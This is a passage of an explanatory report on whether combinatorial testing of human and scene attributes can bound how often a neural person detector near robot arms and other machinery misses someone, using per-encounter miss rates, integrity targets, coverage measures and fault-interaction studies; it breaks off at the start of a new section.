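# Can testing combinations of human attributes bound how often a person detector misses someone?

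## What does it mean to bound how often a detector misses a person?

A person detector is a system that reports from sensor data, usually camera images, whether a person is present and where. Machine builders use detectors to make robot arms, forklifts and excavators slow down or stop before they reach someone. Most detectors today are neural networks, which learn to recognise people from large numbers of labelled images. Nobody writes down the rule such a network applies, so engineers cannot check it line by line and have to judge the detector by testing it. They disagree about which tests would justify trusting a detector with someone's safety, and the disagreement is mostly about how often it fails to report a person who is there.

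When a robot arm packs boxes at a bench where people also work, the usual protection is to stop the arm whenever something enters a fixed zone around it. *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) points out that this treats every object in the zone as a human, so the arm stops for a trolley as readily as for a worker. A learned detector is meant to stop it only when there is a reason to. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a robot with a related device, a learned monitor that uses three-dimensional scans of the workspace to switch the machine between normal speed, reduced speed and a protective stop.

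Such a detector can err in two ways. In a false alarm, it reports a person where there is none, the arm stops, and the factory loses some production. In a miss, it overlooks a person and the arm keeps moving. The maker can trade one error for the other by changing how confident the network must be before it reports anything. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, studied a detector that finds cars in laser scans. Settings that held its wrong detections to about one in a hundred typically discarded two thirds or more of its correct ones. On a road, a false alarm can also be dangerous, since the car may brake for nothing. A packing robot that stops for nothing mostly costs money, so the safety concern there is misses.

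### Frames and encounters

Makers usually report a detector's errors per image. The per-frame miss rate is the share of frames showing a person in which the detector overlooks them. A miss rate per encounter is more useful to the worker. An encounter is one occasion on which a person is where the machine must detect them, however many frames it lasts. If someone walks towards a robot arm for two seconds, a camera that takes 25 frames a second records 50 frames of a single encounter. In this section, the miss rate is the share of encounters in which the detector fails to report the person in time.

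The per-frame miss rate doesn't determine how often a detector misses someone in every frame, because misses may not be independent from one frame to the next. Suppose the detector misses people in 10 per cent of frames, and the arm can stop in time if the detector picks up the person in any one of five frames. If misses were independent, the detector would miss the person in all five with probability 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Now suppose that it detects nine workers out of ten in every frame and never detects the tenth, whose grey overalls match the wall behind. The per-frame miss rate is still 10 per cent, but the probability of missing a worker in all five frames is one in ten, which is ten thousand times higher.

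Whether errors in successive frames are independent, like coin tosses, depends on their cause. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) give examples of both cases in *The missing link*, a template for arguing that an automated car's perception is safe. They think it reasonable to treat errors in successive frames as independent when rain makes the car misjudge the position of oncoming traffic. When the other vehicle's reflective surface causes the error, the error recurs because the surface stays the same. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) builds this persistence into a program that tracks vehicles, by giving each vehicle a hidden property, "detectable" or not, that tends to carry over from one moment to the next. Clothing, posture and a half-hidden position behind a pallet also last far longer than a twenty-fifth of a second, so the coin-toss figure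 is likely to be much too low for people near machines.

*GateTrace* (2026) tests programs that follow people through crowded video, and it counts whole passages in which a program misses a person as well as errors in single frames. One program, ByteTrack, missed none of 18 clearly visible passages but 8 of 18 poorly visible ones that two human reviewers had both confirmed. Pairs of programs ranked in opposite order on the two measures in only 3 of 56 comparisons. Frame scores are therefore a fair guide to which program is better, but a poor guide to how many people it misses. In one video, ByteTrack had worse frame scores than its rival but recovered five more of the poorly visible passages.

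One can also start from the failure rate that is tolerable per occasion and work out how well the network must perform per image. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does this for a braking system that must recognise a sign during taxiing. It starts from a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ sign-detection malfunctions per taxi operation, and treats missing the sign in one image separately from failing to confirm it over several images.

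### From an hourly target to a rate per encounter

Machinery engineers set an integrity target for each safety function, which is the highest rate of dangerous failures allowed per hour. A safety function is the whole chain that carries out one protective action, from the sensor through the controller to the device that stops the motion. Two standards grade these functions. ISO 13849 uses performance levels, from PL a to PL e, and IEC 62061 uses safety integrity levels (SILs). *Machine Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, compares the two scales. PL d and SIL 2 both cover average rates from 10⁻⁷ up to just under 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. PL e and SIL 3 are ten times stricter.

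The level depends on how badly the machine could hurt someone, how often people are exposed to it and whether they could get out of the way. Lundteigen gives the example of a circular saw that could kill the operator, who occasionally opens its door to clear out shavings. The blade is in plain view and there is room to step back, so the saw requires PL d. Thumm and colleagues give the same level as the common target for robots that share a workspace with people. The upper limit of PL d is 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 114 years of continuous operation.

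To turn this into a miss rate one needs the number of encounters per hour. Let people approach the packing arm ten times an hour, and assume that every miss does harm and that nothing else protects them. The arm then causes harm at ten times the miss rate per hour, and keeping that product to 10⁻⁶ means a miss rate of at most 10⁻⁷, one miss in ten million encounters. More generally,

allowed miss rate = T / (k × h),

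where T is the hourly target, k the number of encounters per hour and h the probability that a miss leads to harm. If only one miss in a hundred ends in contact, because the arm moves slowly and people step aside, the detector may miss one person in 100,000. Someone then has to show that the figure of one in a hundred is right. There is a correction in the other direction too. The target applies to the whole chain, so a designer who reserves half of it for the controller and the brakes leaves the detector with 5 × 10⁻⁸.

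The number of encounters matters just as much. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System* (2023) does the same multiplication for driverless freight trains and assumes that an obstacle or degraded sensor data occurs twice a day. At that frequency, a limit of 10⁻⁶ per hour would allow a miss rate of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, which is 120 times the rate allowed at the packing bench.

Thumm and colleagues did this kind of calculation for a camera system that predicts where a person's joints will be in the next fraction of a second. Their unit is one control cycle of 4 milliseconds, so there are 900,000 in an hour. They bounded the chance that a joint would lie outside the predicted region at about 1.3 per cent. They then placed the failed predictions at random around a simulated robot, 2.65 × 10¹¹ times in all, and found four dangerous cases. From these figures they calculated at most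 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, just inside PL d. Almost all of the safety in that result comes from the second step, and so depends on their assumption that a person is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes of each hour. They call the result "necessary but not sufficient" for PL d.

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) lists another SIL 2 limit next to the hourly one: one failure in a hundred uses. That limit is for functions that people seldom use, so it does not apply to a bench with ten encounters an hour. Engineers have long applied these targets to hardware failures, but whether any of them should govern the errors of a learned model is contested. This section uses them as a yardstick.

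### The sum over cells

A detector has no single miss rate that it carries from site to site, because some people are harder to see than others and sites differ in how many of those they have. The operating domain, often called the operational design domain or ODD, is the range of conditions in which the maker intends the detector to work. Within it the maker lists attributes: properties of the person or the scene that can take several values, such as posture or lighting. A cell is one full combination of values, one for each listed attribute, and its exposure is the share of real encounters that fall in it. Since every encounter falls in exactly one cell, the overall miss rate is

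m = e₁m₁ + e₂m₂ + … + e_K m_K,

where K is the number of cells, e is the exposure of each and m with an index is its miss rate. Salay and colleagues use the same sum for automated driving, with a leftover "nominal" condition for every case that none of their special conditions covers. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, a method for estimating the reliability of learned components from field data, form their cells from context values. Rain or no rain, low or high wind, and day or night make eight.

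Two attributes with two values each are enough to show how the sum behaves. The figures here are invented.

| Cell | Exposure | Miss rate in the cell | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright, bright | 0.80 | 0.00001 | 0.000008 |
| Crouching, bright | 0.12 | 0.0001 | 0.000012 |
| Upright, dim | 0.07 | 0.0001 | 0.000007 |
| Crouching, dim | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.000100 |
| All encounters | 1.00 | | 0.000127 |

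The rarest cell accounts for 79 per cent of the misses. A tester who stages equally many encounters in each cell and takes the plain average gets 0.0026, about twenty times the true rate, because that average doesn't weight cells by exposure. Patel and Jung note, for their own error measure, that an overall rate cannot exceed the rate in the worst condition. If the miss rate in every cell is below the limit, the overall miss rate is too, so the tester doesn't need to know the exposures.

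But they require the data within each condition to be distributed in operation as they were in the recordings, and most of the difficulty lies in this requirement. The miss rate of a cell is an average over everything the list leaves out. Suppose one person in a thousand in the upright, bright cell is carrying a large sheet of plasterboard, and the detector misses half of these people. The true rate in the cell is then about 0.0005 instead of 0.00001, and the overall rate is about four times the total in the table. If nobody in the test carried plasterboard, the tester would still measure 0.00001 in that cell, and every cell would look well tested. Carrying plasterboard is an unlisted factor, meaning something that changes the miss rate but is not among the listed attributes. The tester can add it to the list, which doubles the number of cells, but the miss rate in each cell is still an average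 over whatever remains unlisted.

Goldman and Tsotsos make this point about image collections in general. The people who assemble a test set decide on categories and then fill each one with the pictures they can get, which survey statisticians call quota sampling. Weighting the categories afterwards can correct their proportions but cannot remove bias within a category. Herd and colleagues state that their method assumes a roughly constant failure probability within each situation, which is a substantial assumption for a cell as broad as "upright, bright".

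### What a clean test run proves

The alternative is to leave the cells aside and count misses over real encounters. Suppose a detector goes through n encounters without a miss. If its true miss rate is p and the encounters are independent, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. A high p would make a clean run unlikely, so one looks for the value of p at which the probability falls to 5 per cent:

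(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 300 encounters without a miss, we can say with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 1 per cent, and after 3,000, that it is below 0.1 per cent. The confidence level describes the test procedure, which a detector with a miss rate above the bound would pass less than one time in twenty. Showing that the packing arm's miss rate is below 10⁻⁷ would take about thirty million encounters without a miss, and a single miss would raise the number required.

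The derivation does not require a list of factors such as posture, lighting or plasterboard. If the n encounters are a fair sample of those the machine will have, every factor appears in them in its natural proportion, so the bound accounts for it even if no one thought of it. This requires the encounters to be independent and representative, and testers find both hard to achieve.

A data set can contain far fewer independent trials than frames. Patel and Jung ran 240 statistical tests of whether a detector setting still met its error limit after a change of conditions. When they counted each frame as a separate trial, 168 of the tests were conclusive. But frames from one recording are not independent, because they show the same cars on the same road. When they counted each recording as one trial instead, 5 tests were conclusive. Their larger data set had 150 recordings, and showing that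 an error rate is below 1 per cent takes at least 299 trials without an error. Thumm and colleagues also reduced their sample size, because each of their test windows shared 49 of its 50 poses with the next.

An unrepresentative sample is a worse problem, because making it larger doesn't fix it. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a survey in which 250,000 people, chosen non-randomly, were about as informative as ten chosen at random. They think a random sample of images is unattainable in most domains. One exception they give is a hospital that keeps every X-ray it takes in a year, if one year can be assumed to resemble the next, but even that sample represents only that hospital. A fixed robot cell with its own cameras seems more like the hospital than the open road. The maker could record every approach to the arm for months. It is much less clear how well those recordings would represent approaches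 to the same arm in another customer's factory.

### The two arguments

People who make a coverage argument claim that a detector is safe enough because it passed tests covering the listed attributes and their combinations. They would say that engineers know a lot about what makes people hard to see, and that a planned test can put a crouching worker in dim light in front of the camera hundreds of times, while a random sample might contain only a handful of such cases. Like Herd and colleagues, they can add that a single pooled failure rate may hide a serious weakness in one situation.

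People who make a failure-rate argument claim that a detector is safe enough only when measurements show, with a stated confidence, that its miss rate is below the target. They can accept everything in the previous paragraph as good engineering and still object that it gives no miss rate for encounters nobody thought to list. In their view, only a count of misses over representative encounters covers those, and a maker who cannot carry out that count does not yet know the miss rate.

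## How are human attributes listed and their combinations tested?

To make a coverage argument, a detector's maker needs a list of what can vary about people and scenes, and a set of tests small enough to carry out. Combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering, turns the list into the tests. The tester splits each attribute into a few values, rules out combinations that cannot occur and decides how many attributes to combine at a time. A program then generates a short set of test descriptions, and someone has to stage, find or render an image for each.

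### Drawing up the list

A maker can start by asking people who know the site, but those people may only name problems they have already seen. Process engineers use a more systematic technique, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). They divide a plant into components, list the parameters that describe each one, and combine every parameter with a fixed set of guide words such as "no", "more" and "part of". Experts then ask what each combination would mean and what harm it could cause.

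Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues did this for computer vision in *CV-HAZOP*. Their components lie along the path of the light, from its source through the air to the objects in the scene, then through the lens and the sensor to the program that interprets the picture. They spent a year considering the 884 combinations of 52 parameters and 17 guide words. Because some combinations had no meaning and others had several, they ended up with 947 distinct entries. For example, applying "No" to an object's texture gives an object that looks uniform, so a program has nothing to match between two camera views. Plain grey overalls in a factory would come under this entry. The list had grown to over 1,000 entries by the time of *Test Data for Dependable Computer Vision Applications*.

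The team also used the list to check three public data sets for stereo vision, which estimates depth from two cameras. They set aside 552 entries that did not apply to the task and 106 that nobody could judge from the pictures alone. Of the remaining 289 hazards, they found 76 in the street scenes of the KITTI data set, and 57 and 34 in two indoor sets. All three sets lacked many of the effects caused by multiple light sources, the air and the sensor. The team then outlined the hazards they had found and ran six stereo programs on the images. On every data set, every program had a higher error rate inside the outlines than over the whole image, by a factor of 1.05 to 2.23. This suggests that the experts had identified things that are difficult for the programs. The experiment could not reveal difficulties they had failed to think of, because they outlined only hazards on the list.

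A list of hazards still has to become a list of attributes with values. Engineers call the resulting table a Zwicky box. One for a factory might look like this:

| Attribute | Values |
|---|---|
| Posture | standing, bending, crouching, lying |
| Orientation | facing the camera, side-on, facing away |
| Clothing | high-visibility vest, dark overalls, grey overalls, white coat |
| Lighting | bright, dim, backlit |
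| Occlusion | none, legs hidden, one side hidden |
| Carried object | nothing, box, long tool |

Brightness is continuous, so the tester has to divide it into ranges. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) discuss this step in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, for a system that advises pilots how to avoid other aircraft. A range that is too wide can count as covered even if it contains a dangerous region that no test has reached. Narrow ranges avoid this but multiply the number of cells. They compromise by setting the width of each parameter's ranges according to how critical the parameter is.

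### Sixteen tests for 166 pairs

If every combination is possible, the six attributes have 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296 cells. A patient team might stage all of them, but one more attribute with four values would make it 5,184. Pairwise coverage asks for much less. Each value of each attribute only has to appear together with each value of every other attribute in at least one test. Posture and clothing have 16 pairs of values. There are eight ways to pair an attribute that has four values with one that has three, and each gives 12 pairs. The six pairings among the three-valued attributes give 9 pairs each. That makes 16 + 96 + 54 = 166 pairs, and sixteen tests can cover them all. Five tests from one such set are:

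| Test | Posture | Orientation | Clothing | Lighting | Occlusion | Carried object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | standing | facing | vest | bright | none | nothing |
| B | standing | side-on | grey overalls | backlit | legs hidden | long tool |
| C | bending | side-on | white coat | dim | legs hidden | nothing |
| D | crouching | facing | grey overalls | dim | one side hidden | nothing |
| E | lying | facing | grey overalls | dim | one side hidden | box |

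Sixteen tests are enough because each test fixes six values, and six values form 15 pairs. Test A covers standing with the vest, standing with bright light, bright light with nothing carried, and twelve more. Test B shares only one value with test A, so it adds another 15 pairs. Test C repeats one pair from test B, side-on with hidden legs, and adds 14. Together, the sixteen tests could cover up to 240 different pairs, which leaves room for some repetition.

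Covering every pair of values takes at least sixteen tests, because there are sixteen combinations of posture and clothing and each test can include only one. Mathematicians call a set of tests a covering array if, for every choice of t attributes, it includes every combination of their values. *Combinatorial Aspects of Covering Arrays* (Colbourn, 2004) gives a general lower bound on the number of tests, which is the product of the numbers of values for the t attributes with the most values. For three-way coverage of the factory list, that is 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 tests. There are 732 triples of values, and one test contains 20, so the sixteen pairwise tests can cover at most 320 triples, or 44 per cent.

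Without a generator, a tester would probably start from a standard scene and change one thing at a time, which software testers call base-choice testing. Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues show in *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications* that this method covers three quarters of all pairs when every attribute has two values. It covers a smaller share on the factory list, where the standard scene covers 15 pairs and each of the 14 possible changes adds 5, so 15 tests cover 85 of the 166 pairs, or 51 per cent. If the standard scene is a standing person in bright light, none of these tests shows a crouching person in dim light. A better-chosen set of 16 tests covers all 166 pairs.

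According to *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a tutorial from the US standards institute NIST, the number of tests grows roughly as vᵗ log n, where n is the number of attributes, v the number of values each has, and t the number of attributes tested in combination. Adding an attribute therefore adds few tests, while using finer values or a higher t adds many. For ten attributes with four values each, NIST gives 151 tests for full three-way coverage, against more than 900 if the tester draws them at random. *TestifAI* (2026) points out that testers who stop at a low t assume that most failures involve only a few attributes. For person detectors, this assumption needs separate evidence.

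The guarantee from pairwise coverage also depends on how the tester defines the attributes, so a figure of 100 per cent means little without the attribute list. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about pictures, gives an example with altered images and altered texts. If the tester treats the image version as one attribute and the text version as another, pairwise coverage requires every image version with every text version. If the tester instead lists the kind and strength of each alteration as separate attributes, fewer tests are enough, but they guarantee only lower-order combinations. In the factory list, merging lighting and occlusion into a single "visibility" attribute with nine values would raise the minimum from 16 tests to 36, but those 36 would show every posture in every combination of lighting and occlusion, which 16 tests cannot do.

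### From a description to an image

Test E has a person lying on the floor and carrying a box. If the team decides that this cannot happen, it is better to give the generator a rule, "lying excludes box", before it builds the set than to drop the test afterwards. NIST warns against dropping a test with an impossible pair because the test also contains pairs that matter. Test E, for example, is the only one of the sixteen with a lying person in grey overalls. The rule removes 108 of the 1,296 cells and one of the 166 pairs, and sixteen tests are still enough to cover the remaining pairs.

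Such rules can also exclude realistic combinations, such as a person lying down with a long tool, who could be a mechanic under a conveyor. Stefani and colleagues remove a combination only if it is provably impossible or not critical, and keep the doubtful ones.

The remaining tests are only descriptions. Test D, for example, doesn't specify the person's height, distance or background. *ComOpT* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), a tool for testing driving software in a simulator, picks values for such details from ranges, mostly at random. For "cloudy", it uses a cloudiness between 0.3 and 1, with rain up to 0.1 and fog up to 0.3 on the simulator's scales. A tester with actors and a camera chooses these details by hand. Either way, one image stands for a great many situations. In the set above, only test D has a crouching person in dim light, and it represents one of the 108 cells that contain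 this pair.

Rendering makes it easier to produce many images per description and to show dangerous situations without putting people at risk. *SynPeDS* (2022) presents a rendered data set of pedestrians in city streets, with some scenes designed to cover safety-relevant properties systematically. The data set also includes details of each pedestrian and the surroundings, so that others can study coverage. The paper states that the set "does not claim to be complete or free of bias".

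### The Bosch study

In 2020 Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues at Bosch applied the method to image data for automated driving. *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* started from a scene in which a child crosses an intersection in front of a car. Its Zwicky box had ten dimensions. Seven described the surroundings, such as time of day, fog and the state of the road. The other three described the person: adult or child; pedestrian, jogger or cyclist; and high or low contrast with the background. The box had 11,520 states, called cells in this report. A rule that wet or icy roads always show reflections reduced them to 9,216. The open-source generator PICT covered all pairs with 21 tests, one more than the theoretical minimum for this box, and all triples with 73. Eight-way coverage took 4,393 tests, nearly half the number of remaining states.

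The team's eight existing scenarios covered 175 of the 321 possible pairs (54.5 per cent), and 15 more tests covered the rest. To imitate unplanned data collection, the team also drew tests at random, a hundred times for each sample size. Samples of 21 tests missed about 28.5 pairs on average, and samples of 50 missed about 3. Samples of 100 usually covered every pair but sometimes missed one or two. Random collection therefore covers most pairs early, and most of the tests go towards finding the last few. The team gave every value the same chance of being drawn, so random collection would take much longer on a real road or in a real factory, where combinations such as crouching in dim light are rare.

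A second experiment simulated engineers noticing a factor late. It used a larger list that described roads and lanes with 15 dimensions, and PICT covered the list's 6,604 pairs with 420 tests. The team then added road friction, with the values very low, low, normal and high, and assumed that all the old tests had been done at normal friction. The 420 tests covered about 95 per cent of the pairs on the new list, and PICT needed 63 more to cover the rest. If the team had listed friction from the start, 420 tests would have covered every pair. When they assigned friction values to the old tests at random, those tests usually covered the new pairs already. So a late addition requires little extra testing if the factor happened to vary during testing and someone can still find out which value it had in each test. A factory that has recorded people under only one type of lamp will have to make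 new recordings if it adds lamp type to its list.

Gladisch and colleagues don't summarise the tests in a single score because, from a verification perspective, they are "interested in each individual test and not in an aggregate result". They assume that the test set must include every known effect that matters. They also cite work on medical images in which a good overall score hid failures on a subgroup of patients. If the detector failed only test D, a score of 15 out of 16 would not show an engineer which test failed or where to start looking.

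### Asking for more than one image

In ordinary pairwise coverage, one image is enough to cover a pair. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) defines a measure, k-projection coverage, that lets experts require more images. Here k has the same role as t, and each value has a whole-number weight reflecting its importance. Each combination of k values has a quota of images, normally the product of its values' weights. Coverage is the number of images that count towards the quotas, divided by the sum of the quotas.

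Suppose that in the factory list crouching has weight 3, dim light has weight 2 and every other value has weight 1. Crouching in dim light then needs six images, crouching in bright light three, and standing in bright light one. The quotas for the 166 pairs add up to 217. A data set with two images of crouching people in dim light gets credit for two out of six, while 500 images of standing people in bright light earn no more credit than one. The experts choose the weights by judgement, so the weights are not exposures, and a full quota doesn't show how common the situation is.

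The paper also shows that the number of images needed to cover every cell grows exponentially with the number of attributes, while the number needed to cover every combination of k values grows only polynomially for a fixed k. Twenty attributes with three values each have about 3.5 billion cells, but only 1,710 pairs and 30,780 triples. (The paper gives 10,260 triples, apparently by mistake.) If the list has no exclusion rules, a program can compute k-projection coverage in polynomial time. With rules, it has to check whether each combination of k values appears in any permitted cell. This problem is in the class NP, for which no general method is known that is fast in the worst case. Computing the coverage of full cells is harder still, because the program has to count all the permitted cells.

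Finding a smallest set of additional tests takes polynomial time for k = 1. For k = 3, even deciding whether a single new test could raise coverage to a given level is NP-hard. Cheng and colleagues therefore add one test at a time, using an optimisation program to choose the one that helps most. Their example was a detector for cars ahead, described by six attributes. Starting from five existing images, they needed six rendered images to cover the remaining pairs. Despite these worst cases, the method has been used on lists of realistic size. In the Bosch team's example of the crossing child, each run of the generator took at most 11 seconds.

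### Measuring the data one already has

Many makers have recordings before they have a list, but they can still measure what share of the combinations those recordings cover. Kuhn and colleagues show how, using four tests of four yes-or-no attributes. The attributes have 24 possible pairs of values, and 19 appear in the tests, so pairwise coverage is 79 per cent. A stricter measure counts only the pairs of attributes for which all four combinations of values appear. Two of the six pairs meet this standard, which gives 33 per cent. Readers of a coverage figure need to know which measure it uses. Kuhn and colleagues also measured a suite of over 7,000 tests for spacecraft software, which engineers had written without combinations in mind. By the stricter measure, it covered 82 per cent of the pairs of variables.

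Gladisch and colleagues did the same for Cityscapes, a set of street images. The images had no detailed records of weather or of the people in them, so the team used the labels that mark which objects an image shows. They treated each of the 34 kinds of object as an attribute with the values "present" and "absent", which gives 2,244 pairs of values. The training images covered 89.8 per cent of these pairs and the validation images 82.9 per cent. A larger set from Audi, with 10,557 images and 38 kinds of object, covered 96.4 per cent of its pairs.

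The training set lacks about a tenth of the possible pairs of label values, but this is less worrying because most of the missing pairs involve three labels that never changed. For example, the car with the camera appeared in every image, and the licence-plate label in none. A label that never changes leaves at least two of the four possible pairs missing with every other label. By simple counting, these three labels account for 195 of the roughly 229 missing pairs, and without them coverage would be about 98 per cent. Driving further with the same car would not have supplied the pairs that require its absence. The validation set had no image of a tunnel at all, but driving through one could fill that gap. The analysis also could not show whether the people in the images were crouching or standing, because the labels don't record it.

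Test images may also contain combinations that were absent from the training images. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, measure the share of value combinations in one data set that are absent from another. They trained a network on upright handwritten digits and tested it on rotated ones, describing the images by four attributes. At 45 degrees, about one image in six contained a pair of values absent from the training images. The network classified 18 per cent of those images correctly, compared with 49 per cent of the others. The result depended on the choice of attributes. One of the four came from a second network that had learned to compress the images. In early experiments without that attribute, coverage was unrelated to accuracy, because two of the other attributes hardly change when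 a digit is rotated. The survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes a method, CIT4DNN, that relies entirely on regions of such a compressed representation. This method doesn't require a list of attributes, but a safety engineer cannot easily tell what a region corresponds to on the factory floor.

Some human attributes can be derived from existing data. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) uses marked joints to derive leg position, elbow position and body direction for 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. Body directions were fairly even, with 30 to 39 per cent of people seen from each of the front, side and back, but only a quarter of elbows were bent. Where images are unmarked, a general model that handles both pictures and text might supply the labels. Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested four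 such models on recognising properties of the operating domain without special training. Errors in these labels carry over into the coverage figure.

A data set can also leave people out because of how its pictures were collected. For *Open-Attribute Person Retrieval* (2025), researchers wanted pictures of people from surveillance videos, including rare and dangerous situations. They found the people with a detector that looks for body joints, because ordinary detectors often miss someone who is lying down or has fallen. If a factory used an ordinary detector to find people in its recordings, its test set would leave out some of the workers it most needs to include.

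Several papers from 2026 compare data sets with the place where a machine will work. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) finds that existing driving data only partly cover what trucks and trams meet in a city. Trucks and trams have partly overlapping operating domains because of their size and where their sensors can be mounted, so data recorded for one are also useful for the other. Simulated data also have gaps. *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compares recorded traffic from the Argoverse data set with scenes from the CARLA simulator. Four road users met at an intersection and one pulled out of its lane in 8.2 per cent of the recorded scenes and 0.3 per cent of the simulated ones. A measure that requires only one example would still count this pattern as covered in the simulated data.

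*Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) first checks whether the data reflect how situations are distributed over the operating domain, then whether all combinations are present. The order is fixed because correcting the distribution means adding data, which changes the combinations and would invalidate an earlier completeness check.

A maker who finds a gap does not yet know whether the detector has a problem there. In *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps* (2025), a proposal from Bosch and the University of Kassel for perception in automated driving, Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues distinguish data gaps from performance gaps. For each part of the operating domain, they check whether the detector's score reaches its target with sufficient probability. If there are too few images to tell,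 there is a data gap, and if there are enough and the detector clearly falls short, there is a confirmed performance gap. For example, a maker with only three images of crouching people in dim light has a data gap, however well the detector did on them. Moustafa and colleagues propose generating synthetic images for the gaps and retraining on a mix of synthetic and real images, since a network trained on synthetic images alone may do poorly on real ones.

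All these checks start from a list of attributes. In *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026), a model instead compares two groups of images and proposes, in plain words, how they differ. A maker could compare test recordings with a week of images from a customer's site and learn, for example, that people there wear hooded jackets. An engineer can then add hoods to the list.

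## Do misses come from only a few attributes acting together?

Two attribute values can cause a miss together even if neither causes one alone. Engineers call this an interaction, and it can involve more than two attributes. A pairwise test suite includes every pair of values from different attributes, but it may not include a set of four values that causes a miss only when all four are present. Pairwise testing therefore works well only if most misses come from one or two values. Engineers have good evidence that most failures in ordinary software have such simple causes, but a neural network works differently from an ordinary program.

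### The finding in ordinary software

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, counted how many conditions had to hold at once for a program to fail. In their example, a microwave oven fails when someone sets the power to "High" and the time to 20 minutes, so the count is two. They analysed 329 error reports from a NASA system that gathers and stores scientific data, then compared the results with earlier studies of medical devices, the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server.

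About two thirds of the NASA failures were triggered by a single condition. One or two conditions explained 97 per cent of the 109 medical device recalls, and no recall involved more than four. Kuhn (2023), in *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods*, a talk for NIST, says 65 per cent of the recalls had a single cause. The web server's failures tended to require more conditions. According to Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues (2009), a single condition, such as an overlong file name, caused roughly 40 per cent of them, one or two caused about 70 per cent, and up to three caused almost 90 per cent. No browser or server failure required more than six conditions, and NIST has found none that did in the databases and network software it has added since.

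Pairwise testing found a smaller share of the faults in some programs. In the planning software on NASA's Deep Space 1 spacecraft, it found over 80 per cent of the faults that kept the software from producing a correct plan, but only about half of the faults in the engine and interfaces.

These percentages cover only faults that someone reported and diagnosed. More than two thirds of the records for the 342 recalls of software-controlled medical devices didn't give enough detail to count the conditions involved. If complicated failures are harder to write up, the true share with simple causes is lower than 97 per cent. The browser and server figures may instead understate the share of failures with simple causes, because the researchers counted a condition whenever a report left its role unclear.

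NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a web page for software testers, concludes from this work that testing pairs of inputs is not enough. It recommends covering all combinations of four to six inputs. It calls such testing "effectively exhaustive", qualified by "within reason!", but warns that it doesn't guarantee finding every defect.

### Branches and sums

Ordinary programs probably fail in this way because of how people write them. A program chooses what to do at branches, which are instructions such as "if the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300, open the valve". If the code behind that branch contains a mistake, any test that meets both conditions will run it, whatever the other inputs are. A tutorial from the research centre SBA Research (2019) presents a count of the variables named in 7,685 "if" and "while" conditions from aircraft software. The number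 of variables per condition looks to be distributed much like the number of conditions per fault in untested software.

Because of these branches, input coverage can guarantee that tests reach certain parts of a program's code. Suppose a test set covers at least 80 per cent of the value combinations for every group of t variables. If more than 20 per cent of the combinations for some group lead into a certain branch, at least one test must enter that branch, because at most 20 per cent of the combinations are untested. Kuhn states this as a general theorem.

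The first layer of a neural network multiplies pixel values by learned weights and adds up the results, and later layers do much the same with the output of earlier ones. The network has no separate branch for posture or lighting. Finally, the detector compares a confidence score with a threshold. Pixels from a large part of the picture can all shift that score a little, so several mild difficulties can together cause a miss.

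An invented example shows how this can affect a pairwise suite. Suppose a person in an easy scene scores 0.95, and the detector reports anyone who scores at least 0.5. Each of the six attributes on the factory list has one unfavourable value, which lowers the score by 0.1. A person with four unfavourable values scores 0.55 and is reported, while a person with five scores 0.45 and is missed, so no combination of four or fewer attributes can cause a miss.

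Fifteen of the 1,296 cells have the five or more unfavourable values needed for a miss. Whether a suite of sixteen tests includes one of these cells depends on which value of each attribute is unfavourable, and there are 1,296 possible choices. Each test would reveal a miss for only 15 of these choices, so sixteen tests can reveal one for at most 240. The detector therefore passes the whole suite for at least 81 per cent of the choices. If each unfavourable value lowered the score by 0.25 instead, two would be enough for a miss, and every pairwise suite would reveal one.

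Real scores don't fall in equal steps, but nothing in a network's design limits the number of attributes behind a miss to two, or even to six. The example also suggests that it is better to record the scores as well as the misses. A tester who did so would notice that each difficulty lowers the score by about 0.1 and could work out that five of them together are dangerous.

The number of attributes behind a miss depends on how the tester draws up the list, as does the guarantee from pairwise coverage. A worker may be hard to see because grey overalls, a grey wall and flat light leave little contrast. That is an interaction of three attributes if the list has clothing, wall colour and lighting. Gladisch and colleagues listed contrast with the background as an attribute, so on their list the same miss would involve only one. Testers have much less freedom to redefine the inputs of an ordinary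 program, because its code fixes them.

### The case for carrying the finding over

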